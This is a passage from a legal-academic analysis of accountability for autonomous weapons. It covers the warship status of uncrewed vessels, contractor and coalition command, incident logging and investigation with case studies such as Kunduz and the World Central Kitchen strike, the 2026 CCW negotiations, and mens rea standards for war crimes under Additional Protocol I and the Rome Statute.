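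Article 29 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship. The ship must belong to a state's armed forces and carry their external marks. Its commander must be an officer commissioned by the government and named on the service list, and it must be "manned by a crew" under regular military discipline. Warships are immune from the jurisdiction of other states, and on the traditional view only warships may carry out attacks at sea. States adopted similar conditions for converted merchant ships in 1907, largely to prevent a return to privateering, in which private captains fought for profit.

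Suppose a navy sends an uncrewed vessel with missile launchers on a month-long patrol, under the command of a commissioned officer ashore. The condition about the commander is easy to meet on paper, though software could not meet it, because no government can commission a program or hold it to account. The condition about the crew is harder to meet. Read literally, it excludes a vessel with nobody aboard, but read for its purpose, it requires only that the people who run the ship be under military discipline, wherever they sit. The second reading is better because the drafters were worried about undisciplined crews, not absent ones, but no international court has decided the point. If company employees keep the remote watch, the condition would be hard to meet on either reading.

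When an uncrewed vessel loses contact with headquarters, nobody aboard can command it, whereas a submarine in the same position still has its captain. The officer ashore then directs the vessel only through instructions given earlier, so the claim that it remains under command depends on how narrow those instructions were. The same officer might also be the named commander of 30 vessels. Article 29 does not forbid this, but with enough vessels the officer would no longer be directing any of them in the sense that Liivoja and co-authors require.

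An armed vessel without a crew is not necessarily a warship. Devitt describes the Bluebottle, an Australian surveillance vessel that crosses the ocean by itself and switches to remote operation when it has to avoid a collision. If a navy armed it, lawyers would have to decide whether it had become a warship. Ukraine has sunk Russian ships with explosive boats, which are easier to treat as munitions that, like torpedoes, need no captain. But Ukraine has also fired missiles from such boats, and a boat that launches a missile and returns to port looks much more like a ship.

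### Contractors and companies

Armed forces often rely on contractors for the technicians that modern weapons need. IHL binds these contractors, and courts can try them for war crimes. Supply contractors authorised to accompany a force qualify as prisoners of war if captured. But a civilian contractor who launches a munition takes a direct part in hostilities and loses protection from attack while doing so. Unlike soldiers, civilian contractors have no right to fight, so the enemy state may prosecute the launch as an ordinary crime. This alone is a good reason for armed forces to have uniformed personnel activate the weapons.

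Some contractors are subject to military discipline. Since 2006 American courts martial have had jurisdiction over civilians who accompany the forces in the field during a contingency operation, though prosecutors have seldom used it. A separate statute lets ordinary federal courts try defence contractors for serious crimes committed abroad. In Australia, civilians who accompany the forces come under military discipline only if they agree to it in writing. These laws are of little use when a technician skips a sensor check. The commander can usually complain to the company, have the technician removed from the base, or ask the contracting officer to enforce the contract. None of these steps disciplines the technician, though the company may send a better replacement.

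An engineer at the manufacturer's offices is even further away. A notice from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) about a SIPRI briefing in March 2026 describes procurement as the phase in which states carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. The supplier therefore shapes the handler's job before anyone is assigned to it. Executives also have influence at a higher level. Hegseth chose Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Palmer Luckey of the weapons company Anduril to help direct a project on the future of warfare.

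Software updates are the most difficult case, because an update can change a weapon while its crew, orders and appearance stay the same. Directive 3000.09 requires testing to confirm that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. The directive binds the Pentagon, but the supplier is bound only by its contract, which should therefore require it to announce every change and let the force refuse or reverse it. Otherwise a commander might plan a mission using error rates measured before the latest update.

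A digital signature can prove that an update came from the manufacturer, but not that anyone with military authority accepted it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same gap in AI systems generally, because technical protocols can confirm that a system had permission to act without establishing who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes a register that ties each system to an identified legal person, with authority that can be withdrawn. A modest version for weapons would block any update until a named officer approved it. The officer would still need test results for the approval to be more than a formality.

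### Allies and armed groups

States in a coalition normally keep full command of their own troops, even when a foreign general directs the operation. If an allied radar crew supplies the position of an armoured column, the brigade commander who uses it cannot order the crew to look again or punish it for carelessness. The crew answers to its own state, which remains bound by IHL and must not knowingly help another state break international law. The receiving commander must still do what is feasible to verify the target. With an autonomous weapon, this means asking how old the data are and how the ally identified the vehicles, because there may be no further human check before the strike.

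An ally's main sanction is to withdraw its help. The United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025, for political reasons. The suspension showed how much leverage a supplier of data has, but threatening to cut off data is too severe a way to correct a single wrong coordinate. Arms sales raise a similar problem. Directive 3000.09 subjects exports of autonomous weapons to review, but after delivery the buyer's officers decide who may use them, and American certification of handlers does not extend to the buyer's forces.

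Armed groups in civil wars must follow IHL, including the ban on attacking civilians, whether or not they have a disciplined hierarchy. An autonomous weapon makes a weak hierarchy more dangerous because a few fighters can launch it without the training and cooperation that an artillery battery requires. A state that supplies the weapon could make delivery conditional on training or build in limits on where and for how long the weapon operates. Supplying the weapon does not by itself put the fighters under that state's command.

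Outsiders may learn little about how an autonomous weapon was used or who launched it. For example, a UN panel of experts on Libya reported in 2021 that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued retreating fighters in 2020 with drones and other weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2. The panel described the Kargu-2 as programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish whether the weapon had selected its own targets in that fighting, whether it had killed anyone, or who had launched it.

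## How incidents are recorded, reported, investigated and punished

An armed force that investigates its own strike has an advantage over outsiders such as the UN panel in Libya because it holds the orders, the weapon's settings and any data the weapon sent back. Those records can lead to a correction or a punishment only if people pass them up the chain of command, and some of those people may be to blame for the strike.

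### The duty to investigate

The Geneva Conventions require states to search for anyone alleged to have committed a grave breach, such as the wilful killing of civilians, and to try them or hand them over to a state that will. States must also suppress lesser breaches, for which disciplinary action may be enough. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to report breaches to the competent authorities. According to the ICRC's study of customary law, states must also investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their own forces.

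All these duties arise when a breach has occurred or is suspected. But if a loitering munition hits a farmer's car, nobody can tell whether there was a breach until someone has examined the order and the settings, so a force that waits for suspicion may never investigate. In 2019 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy published non-binding guidelines, which recommend that forces routinely record their operations and hold administrative inquiries into incidents that may not be crimes. For autonomous weapons, the safest rule would be to open an inquiry after any engagement that the commander who gave the order did not intend, whether or not anyone seems to be at fault.

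### From the log to a criminal case

Suppose one of the munitions in the brigade's bridge mission hits such a car. The ground station logs the flight, and the handler writes a report of what they saw and did. The tactical commander must first decide whether to stop the other munitions, and must then preserve the records and inform headquarters. American policy requires commanders to report a possible violation of the law of war up the chain of command when the information is credible. Headquarters appoints an officer to conduct a preliminary inquiry. A senior commander, with a legal adviser, then decides whether to close the case, discipline someone or call in criminal investigators.

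Discipline can mean a reprimand, loss of pay or rank, removal from a post, or withdrawal of a handler's certificate. In many countries, courts martial can also try a soldier for neglect of duty, which is usually much easier to prove than a war crime.

The commander's assessment is a weak step because the officer who approved the search area may also decide whether the strike needs reporting. Soldiers' reports can be unreliable for the same reason. In March 2025 Israeli troops killed 15 Palestinian medics and rescue workers near Rafah. The army first said their vehicles had approached without lights, but a video from a dead medic's phone showed the lights on. The army later dismissed a deputy battalion commander, partly for giving an incomplete and inaccurate report. These were ground troops, and AI had no known part in the killings, but the video mattered because the unit could not alter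 it. A ground station could offer similar protection by immediately copying each log entry to a headquarters outside the unit. If every entry also contained a digital fingerprint of the previous one, anyone checking the copy could detect a later change.

Investigators also have to choose between learning quickly and gathering evidence for a trial. Israeli law generally keeps what soldiers say in operational debriefings out of criminal proceedings, and American safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality. Soldiers are more likely to admit mistakes under such rules, which helps a force correct a dangerous setting before the next mission. But criminal investigators then have to start again, perhaps weeks later. Machine logs reduce this problem because both kinds of investigation can use the same logs.

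### What the records must contain

A reviewer has to work out whether the munition hit the car because of a bad order, a handler's mistake, a technical fault or enemy interference.

| Cause | What would point to it | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bad order | The crew and the munition followed the order, but its area, duration or target types exposed civilians | The order, the planner's traffic estimate, the error rates the planner had, and who approved it |
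| Handler's mistake | The settings differ from the order, or the handler missed a visible warning with time to abort | Each entry with a name and time, the display as the handler saw it, and any abort command |
| Technical fault | The settings were right, but the munition left its area or struck something outside its target profile | Software version, sensor images, match scores, maintenance history |
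| Enemy interference | The munition's position or data link changed in a way that neither the crew nor the software commanded | Satellite and inertial positions, signal strength, jamming reports from nearby units |

False satellite signals broadcast by an enemy can look like a broken receiver at first. Either could make a munition three kilometres outside its box appear on the screen to be inside it. An inertial sensor, which estimates position from the munition's own movements, helps to expose the false position. If the positions reported by neighbouring units' receivers jumped at the same moment, interference is more likely than a broken receiver.

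Investigators cannot answer every question from the weapon's log. If the target profile matches tractors, that is a technical fault, but the order to use the munition among tractors may also have been a bad one. That depends on whether the test results had reached the planner, so investigators need the staff's emails and briefing papers as much as the flight data.

If the software has learned from examples, its log might record that the car matched the profile with a score of 0.93 without giving any reason. Investigators can remove the roof rack or the shadow from the stored image, run the same software again, and see whether the score falls. This test gives a partial explanation, but it is possible only if the force has kept both the image and the exact version of the software.

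A loitering munition usually destroys its memory when it strikes, and enemy troops may collect whatever survives, so the crew has to receive the important data before impact. If jamming blocks the transmission, the force may have only its launch records. These can show a bad order or a wrong setting, but investigators can seldom use them to tell a fault from interference.

Reports also need to travel beyond the unit. Suppose that six brigades fly the same mission, that the munitions in each meet ten tractors, and that three brigades each strike one by mistake. The staffs believe that the error rate is 0.5% per vehicle. At that rate, a brigade has about a 5% chance of hitting at least one of its ten tractors, so each of the three might put its strike down to bad luck. A headquarters that pools all 60 tractors would calculate the chance of three or more mistakes as:

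1 − 0.995^60 − 60 × 0.005 × 0.995^59 − 1,770 × 0.005² × 0.995^58 ≈ 0.3%

It would have good reason to suspect the target profile and ground the munitions. The calculation works only if the brigades also report the tractors that the munitions correctly ignored. No one would do this by hand after an uneventful mission, so reporting from the log would have to be automatic.

### Traceability and explainability in the 2026 text

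In its last week of talks, the CCW expert group argued about a draft measure that asked for autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A separate paragraph required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 2 September, Pakistan called the four concepts the "load-bearing connection" between control and accountability. People can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if its behaviour is predictable, and that judgement is useful only if the weapon then behaves that way reliably. Pakistan argued that, after a strike, nobody can establish individual accountability or investigate effectively unless the designers have built in traceability and explainability.

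The Chair used this argument to answer Turkey's doubts about individual criminal responsibility, saying that the text contained such terms because that responsibility was difficult to attribute.

Russia objected that it did not understand what the terms meant or how states would apply them, but offered to help define them. The objection had some merit, since "traceable" could mean anything from noting the launch time to storing every sensor image. The next day, an observer from Nottingham University proposed defining traceability as "recording, retaining, and reconstructing" a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour, and explainability as understanding them under foreseeable conditions of use, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript.

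By then the Chair had dropped "explainable", which Chile, Austria, Peru and others regretted. The United States still preferred to delete the whole measure. Israel supported this and objected especially to "traceable", because it saw no precise standard or clear link to IHL. Pakistan answered that it could not see how states could ensure accountability without traceability. That is too broad as a general claim, because investigators have often established what happened from witnesses and ordinary recordings. Pakistan's argument is much stronger for a weapon that is out of contact, since nobody saw the target it selected.

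Russia objected that the paragraph on internal mechanisms interfered in domestic affairs. Pakistan pointed out that the paragraph prescribed no forum or procedure, and that customary law already required states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. The United States considered the mechanisms good practice but not an obligation. By 3 September the draft no longer contained the words "investigate" and "report". The United Kingdom noticed that the sentence now lacked an object and suggested mechanisms for "addressing incidents". The United States proposed saying that states "need to" have such mechanisms, while Russia would accept only that states "are encouraged to" have them.

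None of the four terms survived in the adopted report, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly 한겨레21. Moon A-young of the peace group PEACEMOMO, who watched the talks, told the magazine that dropping them weakened the basis for tracing what went wrong after an accident. According to the United Nations transcript, when the Chair presented the report the following week, he described a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, along with measures on responsibility and accountability. A requirement to understand a weapon before launch does not oblige anyone to record what the weapon did. States must still investigate war crimes, but each state can decide what its weapons should log.

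### Kunduz, 2015

Most investigations that can test this process concern strikes that people decided on. On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew meant to attack a building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had seized.

The US military's investigation, published in redacted form in April 2016, found elements of all four causes. The crew had taken off early, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites. A communications failure kept the aircraft from sending video or receiving updates. The aircraft then moved away to avoid a suspected missile, and from the new position its sensors placed the target's coordinates in an open field. The crew looked for a building that matched a verbal description and chose the hospital. About a minute before firing,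 they sent its coordinates to a headquarters that had the list of protected sites, but nobody there matched the coordinates to the list. MSF staff telephoned during the attack, but it continued.

The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures ranging from removal from command to reprimands, counselling and retraining. Nobody was court-martialled. The Pentagon accepted that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but said the attack was not a war crime because they had not known they were striking a hospital. MSF argued that this did not rule out a grave breach. It asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body created under Additional Protocol I, but the United States and Afghanistan did not give the consent the commission needed.

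Investigators were able to reconstruct the crew's reasoning from cockpit recordings and interviews with the people involved. If an autonomous munition had selected the hospital as its target, only its sensor data and software could have replaced those interviews.

### The World Central Kitchen convoy, 2024

On 1 April 2024 an Israeli drone struck three cars one after another in Gaza, killing seven people working for the charity World Central Kitchen. The charity had agreed its movements with the Israeli army.

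The army published its findings within four days. Its soldiers had seen what they took to be a gunman on an aid truck and had wrongly concluded that gunmen were travelling in the cars. They mistook a bag for a rifle, and the drone's camera could not pick up the charity's logos in the dark. The people directing the strikes had not received the convoy's details. The inquiry concluded that the strikes had seriously violated the army's orders and procedures.

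The Israeli army dismissed a colonel and a major and reprimanded three more senior commanders, including the head of its Southern Command. The Australian government appointed Mark Binskin, a former chief of Australia's armed forces, to review the case. He watched the drone footage and judged the army's inquiry timely and, with some exceptions, sufficient. World Central Kitchen wanted an independent commission, arguing that an army cannot credibly investigate its own failure. A year after the strikes, Israel's military prosecutors had not announced whether they would charge anyone. The main dispute is whether the soldiers could reasonably have believed they were attacking gunmen, particularly by the third strike.

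Failing to pass on the convoy's details would be just as dangerous with an autonomous weapon. A munition with a target profile covering only vehicles would not have responded to the bag that was mistaken for a rifle, but it might have struck the cars because their size matched the profile.

### Strikes with reported AI targeting

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab. Iranian officials said more than 150 people died, most of them children. According to American press reports in March, a preliminary military inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible and had relied on outdated intelligence, in which the school was still part of a neighbouring naval base. The reports did not name anyone who had been punished. Members of Congress asked whether AI had helped select or check the target, because American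 forces were using the Maven targeting software in the war.

The out-of-date entry was a reported finding, but AI's role at Minab was only alleged. The two could be connected, because software that processes a target list faster can also pass an old mistake to the launch crew faster. To find out, investigators would need to know when someone last checked the building, whether the software displayed that date, and who approved the strike. A missile sent to fixed coordinates is not an autonomous weapon, so the people who chose the target remain responsible for that choice, and an inquiry can question them.

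A July 2026 strike in Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region comes much closer to the definition. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a small Russian drone that its operators had programmed to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. The drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. Forensic analysis showed that it had no link to an operator and was steering itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. The article mentions no Russian inquiry or punishment.

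Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when such drones fly under jamming, nobody can verify what they detected or targeted, even afterwards. The Zaporizhzhia case partly contradicts this, since wreckage on Ukrainian territory yielded useful evidence. But an investigator would also need the orders and settings, which presumably remained in Russia.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz also asks who intended the deaths, given that the operators chose a category of target and not a victim. An investigator could start with the easier question of why anyone thought the tanks were a lawful target. A petrol station is a civilian object unless its use or purpose makes it a military objective. If nobody had grounds to believe the station was a military objective, the order was unlawful before the drone took off, and an investigator could show this without a flight log.

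### Whether internal discipline deters

These cases give little sign that internal discipline reliably prevents further mistakes. In August 2021, six years after Kunduz, an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, after its operators had spent hours misreading an aid worker's movements. The Air Force's inspector general found errors but no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. Action on Armed Violence, a British research charity, examined 52 cases between October 2023 and June 2025 in which the Israeli army said it had investigated or would investigate alleged abuses. In 46 of them (88%), the army had found no fault or had announced no outcome, and one case ended in a prison sentence.

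The charity's figures cover only cases reported in the English-language media, some of them recent. A low rate of punishment also does not show how many allegations were well founded, and no one can count the strikes that soldiers called off because they feared an inquiry. But criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity does, and the recorded rate of punishment is low.

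Discipline may deter a handler from skipping a check or a planner from leaving out the traffic estimate, but it only affects choices and could not have repaired the gunship's communications at Kunduz. With an autonomous weapon, more of the likely causes lie in software and test data, so reprimanding the handler alone would leave the next crew facing the same risk. Grounding the munition or narrowing its target profile may prevent more deaths than punishing its crew.

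Defenders of military investigations reply that critics undervalue insiders, who have access to classified video, understand the equipment and can act within days, as the Israeli army did in 2024. A reprimand or removal from command can end an officer's career, even if it looks mild to outsiders. Defenders also argue that treating honest mistakes as crimes would make soldiers hide them, leaving everyone less safe. The law does not clearly forbid armed forces from investigating themselves. In 2013, an Israeli commission led by the retired judge Jacob Turkel concluded that Israel's system generally met the country's international obligations, although it criticised the use of operational debriefings to decide whether to open criminal investigations.

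Speed and expertise are persuasive reasons for an armed force to run the first inquiry itself, especially when other munitions with the same software are still flying. They do not justify letting officers who approved the mission make the final decision on punishment, or keeping the findings secret. An armed force could have its own specialists establish the facts, then give the logs and the case to prosecutors outside that chain of command.

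## When the person who used the weapon is guilty of a war crime

Someone is directly liable for a war crime only if they did what the law prohibits and had the required state of mind at the time. Proving that civilians died in a strike is therefore not enough. With an autonomous weapon, the accused may be the handler who launched it or the commander who ordered the launch. According to *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025), no one had been prosecuted as of May 2025 for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting. For now, lawyers have to reason from cases about older weapons.

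### The prohibited conduct

Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute, the treaty that the International Criminal Court (ICC) applies, both make it a crime to attack civilians or launch a disproportionate attack. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) compares the two sets of definitions. Under the Protocol, an attack on civilians is a crime only if it is wilful and causes death or serious injury. The Statute punishes "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians, whether or not anyone is hurt. If a munition aimed at civilians on a bus fails to explode, the user may have committed a crime under the Statute but not under the Protocol.

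The crime of disproportionate attack is narrower than the rule of proportionality, because under both treaties a person commits it only by launching an attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. A planner who forgets to check the bus timetable may therefore break the rule without committing the crime. The Statute also requires the harm to be "clearly" excessive compared with the "overall" military advantage. Because the Protocol defines the crime with the words "in the knowledge", recklessness is probably not enough to convict under either treaty. The dispute over recklessness mainly concerns the crime of attacking civilians.

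Many mistaken strikes by autonomous weapons would fit neither crime well. If a commander sends munitions to find tanks and one of them selects a bus, it is not clear that the commander directed an attack against the bus. The strike may be better described as an indiscriminate attack, meaning one that is not directed at a specific military objective, but Bo and colleagues point out that neither treaty makes this a separate crime. Failing to take precautions is not a war crime either, although it can help prove that a commander meant to hit civilians.

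Judges have sometimes treated an indiscriminate attack as an attack on civilians. In 1995 Milan Martić, a leader of the Croatian Serbs, ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb that killed seven people. The Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) found that the unguided rockets could not hit specific targets in the city from the range at which they were fired, and it convicted Martić of attacking civilians. The judgment suggests that a weapon's known inaccuracy can count against the person who orders its use. But Martić had also threatened to attack Zagreb, so the judges did not have to infer his intent from the rockets' inaccuracy alone.

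### "Wilfully" against "intent and knowledge"

The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I interprets "wilfully" to include recklessness. Under this reading, the term covers someone who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen, and excludes ordinary negligence. The ICTY took the same view in several cases about attacks on civilians. Lawyers in continental Europe use a similar concept, *dolus eventualis*, for a person who foresees a harmful result and reconciles themselves to it. Under either concept, the accused must have been aware of the risk, so someone who never thought about it was at most negligent.

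Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless the Statute provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes* (Greipl, 2023) traces how ICC judges have interpreted these words. In 2007 a pre-trial chamber in the case of Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga held that they covered *dolus eventualis*. Two years later, in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, another chamber rejected that reading and required "virtual certainty". In 2014 the judges who tried Germain Katanga held that the person must find it nearly impossible to imagine that the consequence will not follow. This stricter reading now prevails at the court.

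Scholars disagree about whether "intentionally", the word used in the provision on attacking civilians, means the same as "intent and knowledge" in the general rule, Article 30. If it is broader, the ICC could convict a reckless attacker without changing that rule.

### A user who knows only the error rate

The choice of standard matters most for people who do not want to hit civilians but know that the weapon sometimes will. In the brigade's bridge mission, the staff calculated a 14% chance that the munitions would strike at least one civilian vehicle by mistake. That is far from virtual certainty, so under the ICC's prevailing reading, a commander who launched the mission did not intend to hit a civilian vehicle. Under the Protocol, a court could ask whether the commander accepted the risk and whether taking it was justified. The risk might be justified if the tanks were about to overrun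 a town, and unjustified if guided munitions could have stopped them just as well.

Repeating the mission complicates matters. Suppose that the commander orders it 50 times, with 30 civilian vehicles in the area each time and independent errors. The chance of at least one wrongful strike is then:

1 − 0.995^1,500 ≈ 99.9%

The commander can be virtually certain that the munitions will eventually hit civilians, but never that a particular launch will. A defence lawyer would argue that the crime concerns a particular attack, and that any long bombing campaign makes some mistaken strike practically certain. This argument is strong, because if certainty about the whole campaign were enough, almost every commander in a long war would be a war criminal. But it also means that an army could keep every launch below the ICC's threshold, however many civilians died in total.

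Bo (2021) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* for interpreting the crime of attacking civilians to include *dolus eventualis* and recklessness, which would better reflect the guilt of someone who knowingly accepts that an attack using AI may kill civilians. The article deals with semi-autonomous weapons and software that supports targeting decisions, but the problem is the same for a searching munition. Bo also concludes that even the lower standard would not be met in most cases, because working with such a system changes what its users notice and believe. A handler who trusts a display that labels a target "tank" may not be aware that it could be a bus. Lowering the standard would therefore make it easier to convict a staff that had recorded the risk than a crew that had never been told of it.

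Kevin Jon Heller, another international criminal lawyer, thinks critics exaggerate the problem. He argues that gaps in accountability count against autonomous weapons only if they are larger than the gaps that already exist for human soldiers (Heller 2023). A soldier who destroys an ambulance in the honest belief that it is a tank is not guilty of a war crime, even if the belief was grossly negligent. A bombardier is not guilty either if an unexpected wind carries his bombs into a town.

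Replying to Heller, Bo (2025) objects that the existing gap is not inevitable, and that the word "mistake" can conceal a series of linked failures by people and machines. Bo also points out that there is no agreed tolerable error rate for autonomous weapons, and few statistics on human targeting errors to compare them with. Heller answers in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) that all soldiers and all weapons make errors. Heller sees no moral reason to reject a machine if its errors kill fewer civilians.

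Heller's comparison is a good argument against banning autonomous weapons on the ground that they create an accountability gap, but it doesn't settle how much risk a user may knowingly take. The soldier in the ambulance example is mistaken about the vehicle, whereas a commander who has read the test report may have a correct estimate of how often the munition fails. Heller accepts that such a commander can be criminally responsible where the law includes recklessness, and that operators can hardly plead ignorance if they keep using a weapon they know has behaved unpredictably, so he and Bo are closer on this case than their exchange suggests.

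### Four versions of the bus strike

Suppose that during the bridge mission a munition hits a civilian bus and kills twelve passengers. Whether anyone is guilty depends on how it happened.

| What happened | Protocol I ("wilfully") | ICC (intent and knowledge, as judges now read it) |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Commander and handler guilty | Commander and handler guilty |
| Known high error rate ignored | Commander probably guilty; handler too if aware of the risk | Probably nobody, unless a strike was virtually certain |
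| Careless set-up | Nobody | Nobody |
| Unforeseeable fault | Nobody | Nobody |

In the first version, the commander wants to stop villagers from leaving. On the commander's order, the handler loads a target profile that matches buses and places the search area over the evacuation road. Both want civilians to die, and it makes no difference to their guilt that the munition selected the particular bus.

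Greipl sees a possible problem with crimes that require a particular result, such as killing a wounded soldier. A minority of scholars read "intent and knowledge" to require that the accused both want the result and know that it will follow. On that reading, someone who used an unpredictable weapon to commit murder could escape conviction because they were not sure it would work. Most scholars reject this reading, and the outcome would be perverse. Greipl also discusses a weapon that kills a different wounded soldier from the one its user had in mind. English law would transfer the intent to the actual victim, while German courts would convict the user of attempting to kill one person and negligently killing the other. In the bus case, it should not matter if the munition hits a different bus, because the crime is attacking civilians, whoever they are.

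In the second version, the commander has read a report that the munition mistakes 20% of buses for armoured vehicles in low evening sun. Four buses will use the road that evening. If the errors are independent, the chance of hitting at least one is 1 − 0.8^4, or about 59%. Guided munitions are available, but the commander finds them inconvenient and launches this one anyway. Under the Protocol, a prosecutor would have a strong case for recklessness, because the commander knew of a serious risk and had no good reason to take it. A handler who had read the same report could also be guilty, but not one who saw only a normal order to search for tanks.

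At the ICC, 59% would probably not be enough. No court has translated "virtual certainty" into a percentage, but if it meant 99%, the munition would have to mistake about 68% of buses for armoured vehicles for four buses to create that level of risk. A prosecutor could still argue, as in Martić's case, that using such an inaccurate weapon near a bus route showed an intention to hit civilians. That argument would be difficult to make if the record showed that the commander was trying to destroy tanks.

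In the third version, the handler swaps two digits of a coordinate, which moves the search area onto a bus route, and then skips the final check. The handler was careless but did not foresee that the weapon would hit a bus, so the conduct meets neither treaty's standard. National law may be stricter. According to Bo and colleagues, some states criminalise certain war crimes committed through negligence, and others could use military discipline or ordinary offences that cover negligent deaths. A soldier's immunity for acts of war is no defence to such a charge if the strike violated IHL. The case would also change if the screen had displayed a warning that the area overlapped a bus route and the handler had read and dismissed it, because a court could then find that the handler knew of the risk.

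In the fourth version, a processor develops a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed, and the munition misidentifies the bus as a tank. Nobody is guilty, just as nobody would be if a normally reliable cruise missile went off course. It is hard to decide what counts as unforeseeable. Users may generally assume that the people who developed and tested a weapon did their work properly, so the brigade would not be at fault if the supplier had skipped its hot-weather trials. Someone at the supplier might have been negligent, but that would not make the strike a war crime.

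Suppose instead that the same faulty munition can release several small charges, so it survives its first attack. It then turns towards a second bus, and the handler sees this with 30 seconds left to abort and deliberately does nothing. The launch was innocent, so a conviction would have to rest on the failure to stop the weapon. The Asser Institute's *New publication* describes an article in which Bo examines a similar case, where a weapon programmed to attack tanks targets a bus full of civilians.

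The Protocol's requirement of death or serious injury usually makes prosecution harder, but it may help the prosecution here because, according to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), committing a crime through inaction seems to be possible only for crimes defined by a result. The Protocol also requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act. The drafters of the Rome Statute considered a general rule on omissions but could not agree on one. The handler could therefore be guilty under some national laws, but a conviction at the ICC would be doubtful. If the commander launched more munitions of the same type the next day without finding out what had gone wrong, the fault would no longer be unforeseeable, and the case would resemble the second version.

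### When several people each contribute a part

In these examples, one or two people know all the relevant facts. In practice, the planner, the commander, the handler and the supplier may each make only part of the decision. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person can be liable for committing a crime alone, jointly with others or through another person, and for ordering, soliciting, inducing or assisting one.

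Ordering is the most natural charge against a commander. In the deliberate version, the commander is guilty without touching the controls, and the handler who carries out the order is guilty too. The ICTY also accepted this charge where the accused knew of a substantial likelihood that someone would commit a crime in carrying out the order. Joint commission requires a common plan that includes the crime. A planner who agrees with the other two to search for and attack buses could be guilty of the whole attack, even after only drawing the search area. But three people who plan a lawful attack on tanks do not share a criminal plan just because the munition hits a bus.

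A commander who deceives an innocent handler can commit the crime through another person. Suppose the commander wants to hit the evacuation buses, tells the handler that the road is closed to civilians, and supplies a profile that the handler believes matches only tanks. Article 25 allows the court to convict the commander whether or not the handler is guilty. A handler who deliberately misuses the munition commits the crime directly, because the munition is an instrument and not a "person". Someone who lays a mine on a path to a school likewise commits the killing, although a child's step sets it off. Bo's 2025 article reports the lawyer Paola Gaeta's doubt about whether a strike caused by a system's failure counts as the user's act at all. This doubt matters little where the munition did what its user wanted. It is more serious in the unforeseeable version, but there the user lacks the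 required state of mind anyway.

Heller uses the law on aiding and abetting to argue that accountability can be easier when many people are involved. In Heller's example, an autonomous weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The programmer knew about this weakness but the officer who launched the weapon did not, so Heller argues that a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

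Aiding normally requires someone else to have committed a crime, and the officer in the example has not. Article 25 also requires anyone who assists a crime to do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A prosecutor could instead argue that the programmer committed the crime through the innocent officer, but would then have to prove that the programmer had the state of mind the crime itself requires. A programmer who wanted policemen to die would meet that requirement, but one who hid the defect to save a contract would at most have been reckless, which is not enough under the ICC's prevailing reading.

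Heller's argument also assumes that at least one person knew enough. Suppose the weapon reviewer knows that the munition mistakes 20% of buses for armoured vehicles, but has never heard of the bridge mission. The planner knows that four buses will pass, but has only the average error rate of 0.5%. Launching would be reckless for someone who knew what both of them know, but neither is reckless alone, and a court cannot combine their knowledge to establish a guilty mind. If the reviewer had sent the planner the full test report, the planner could have changed the mission or would have had to answer for going ahead.

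### Proposals to punish reckless or negligent use

Bo makes the most modest proposal, which is to interpret the existing crime of attacking civilians as including recklessness or *dolus eventualis*. Greipl thinks this would encourage armed forces and developers to set clear standards for how predictable a weapon must be before anyone uses it, and would stop people from using a system's unpredictability as an excuse.

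The main legal objection to reading a lower standard into Article 30 of the Rome Statute is that Article 22 requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. If the ICC changed its reading of Article 30, the lower standard would also apply to crimes unrelated to AI. States could avoid this by amending the definition of the crime of attacking civilians, or by punishing reckless attacks under their own laws. National laws seem more realistic, since states can adopt them without waiting for an international agreement.

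Others have suggested strict liability, under which a prosecutor would not have to prove intent, knowledge or even negligence. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) discuss a version by Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake, based on the ICTY's broadest form of "joint criminal enterprise". Under that doctrine, a person who joined a criminal plan could be guilty of other foreseeable crimes that members of the group committed. Scharf and Bazzy object that the doctrine still requires foreseeability, so it does not support strict liability. They add that the Rome Statute does not include this form of the doctrine, and that the tribunal for Khmer Rouge crimes in Cambodia refused to apply it. The doctrine also requires a shared criminal purpose, which a unit hunting enemy tanks does not have.

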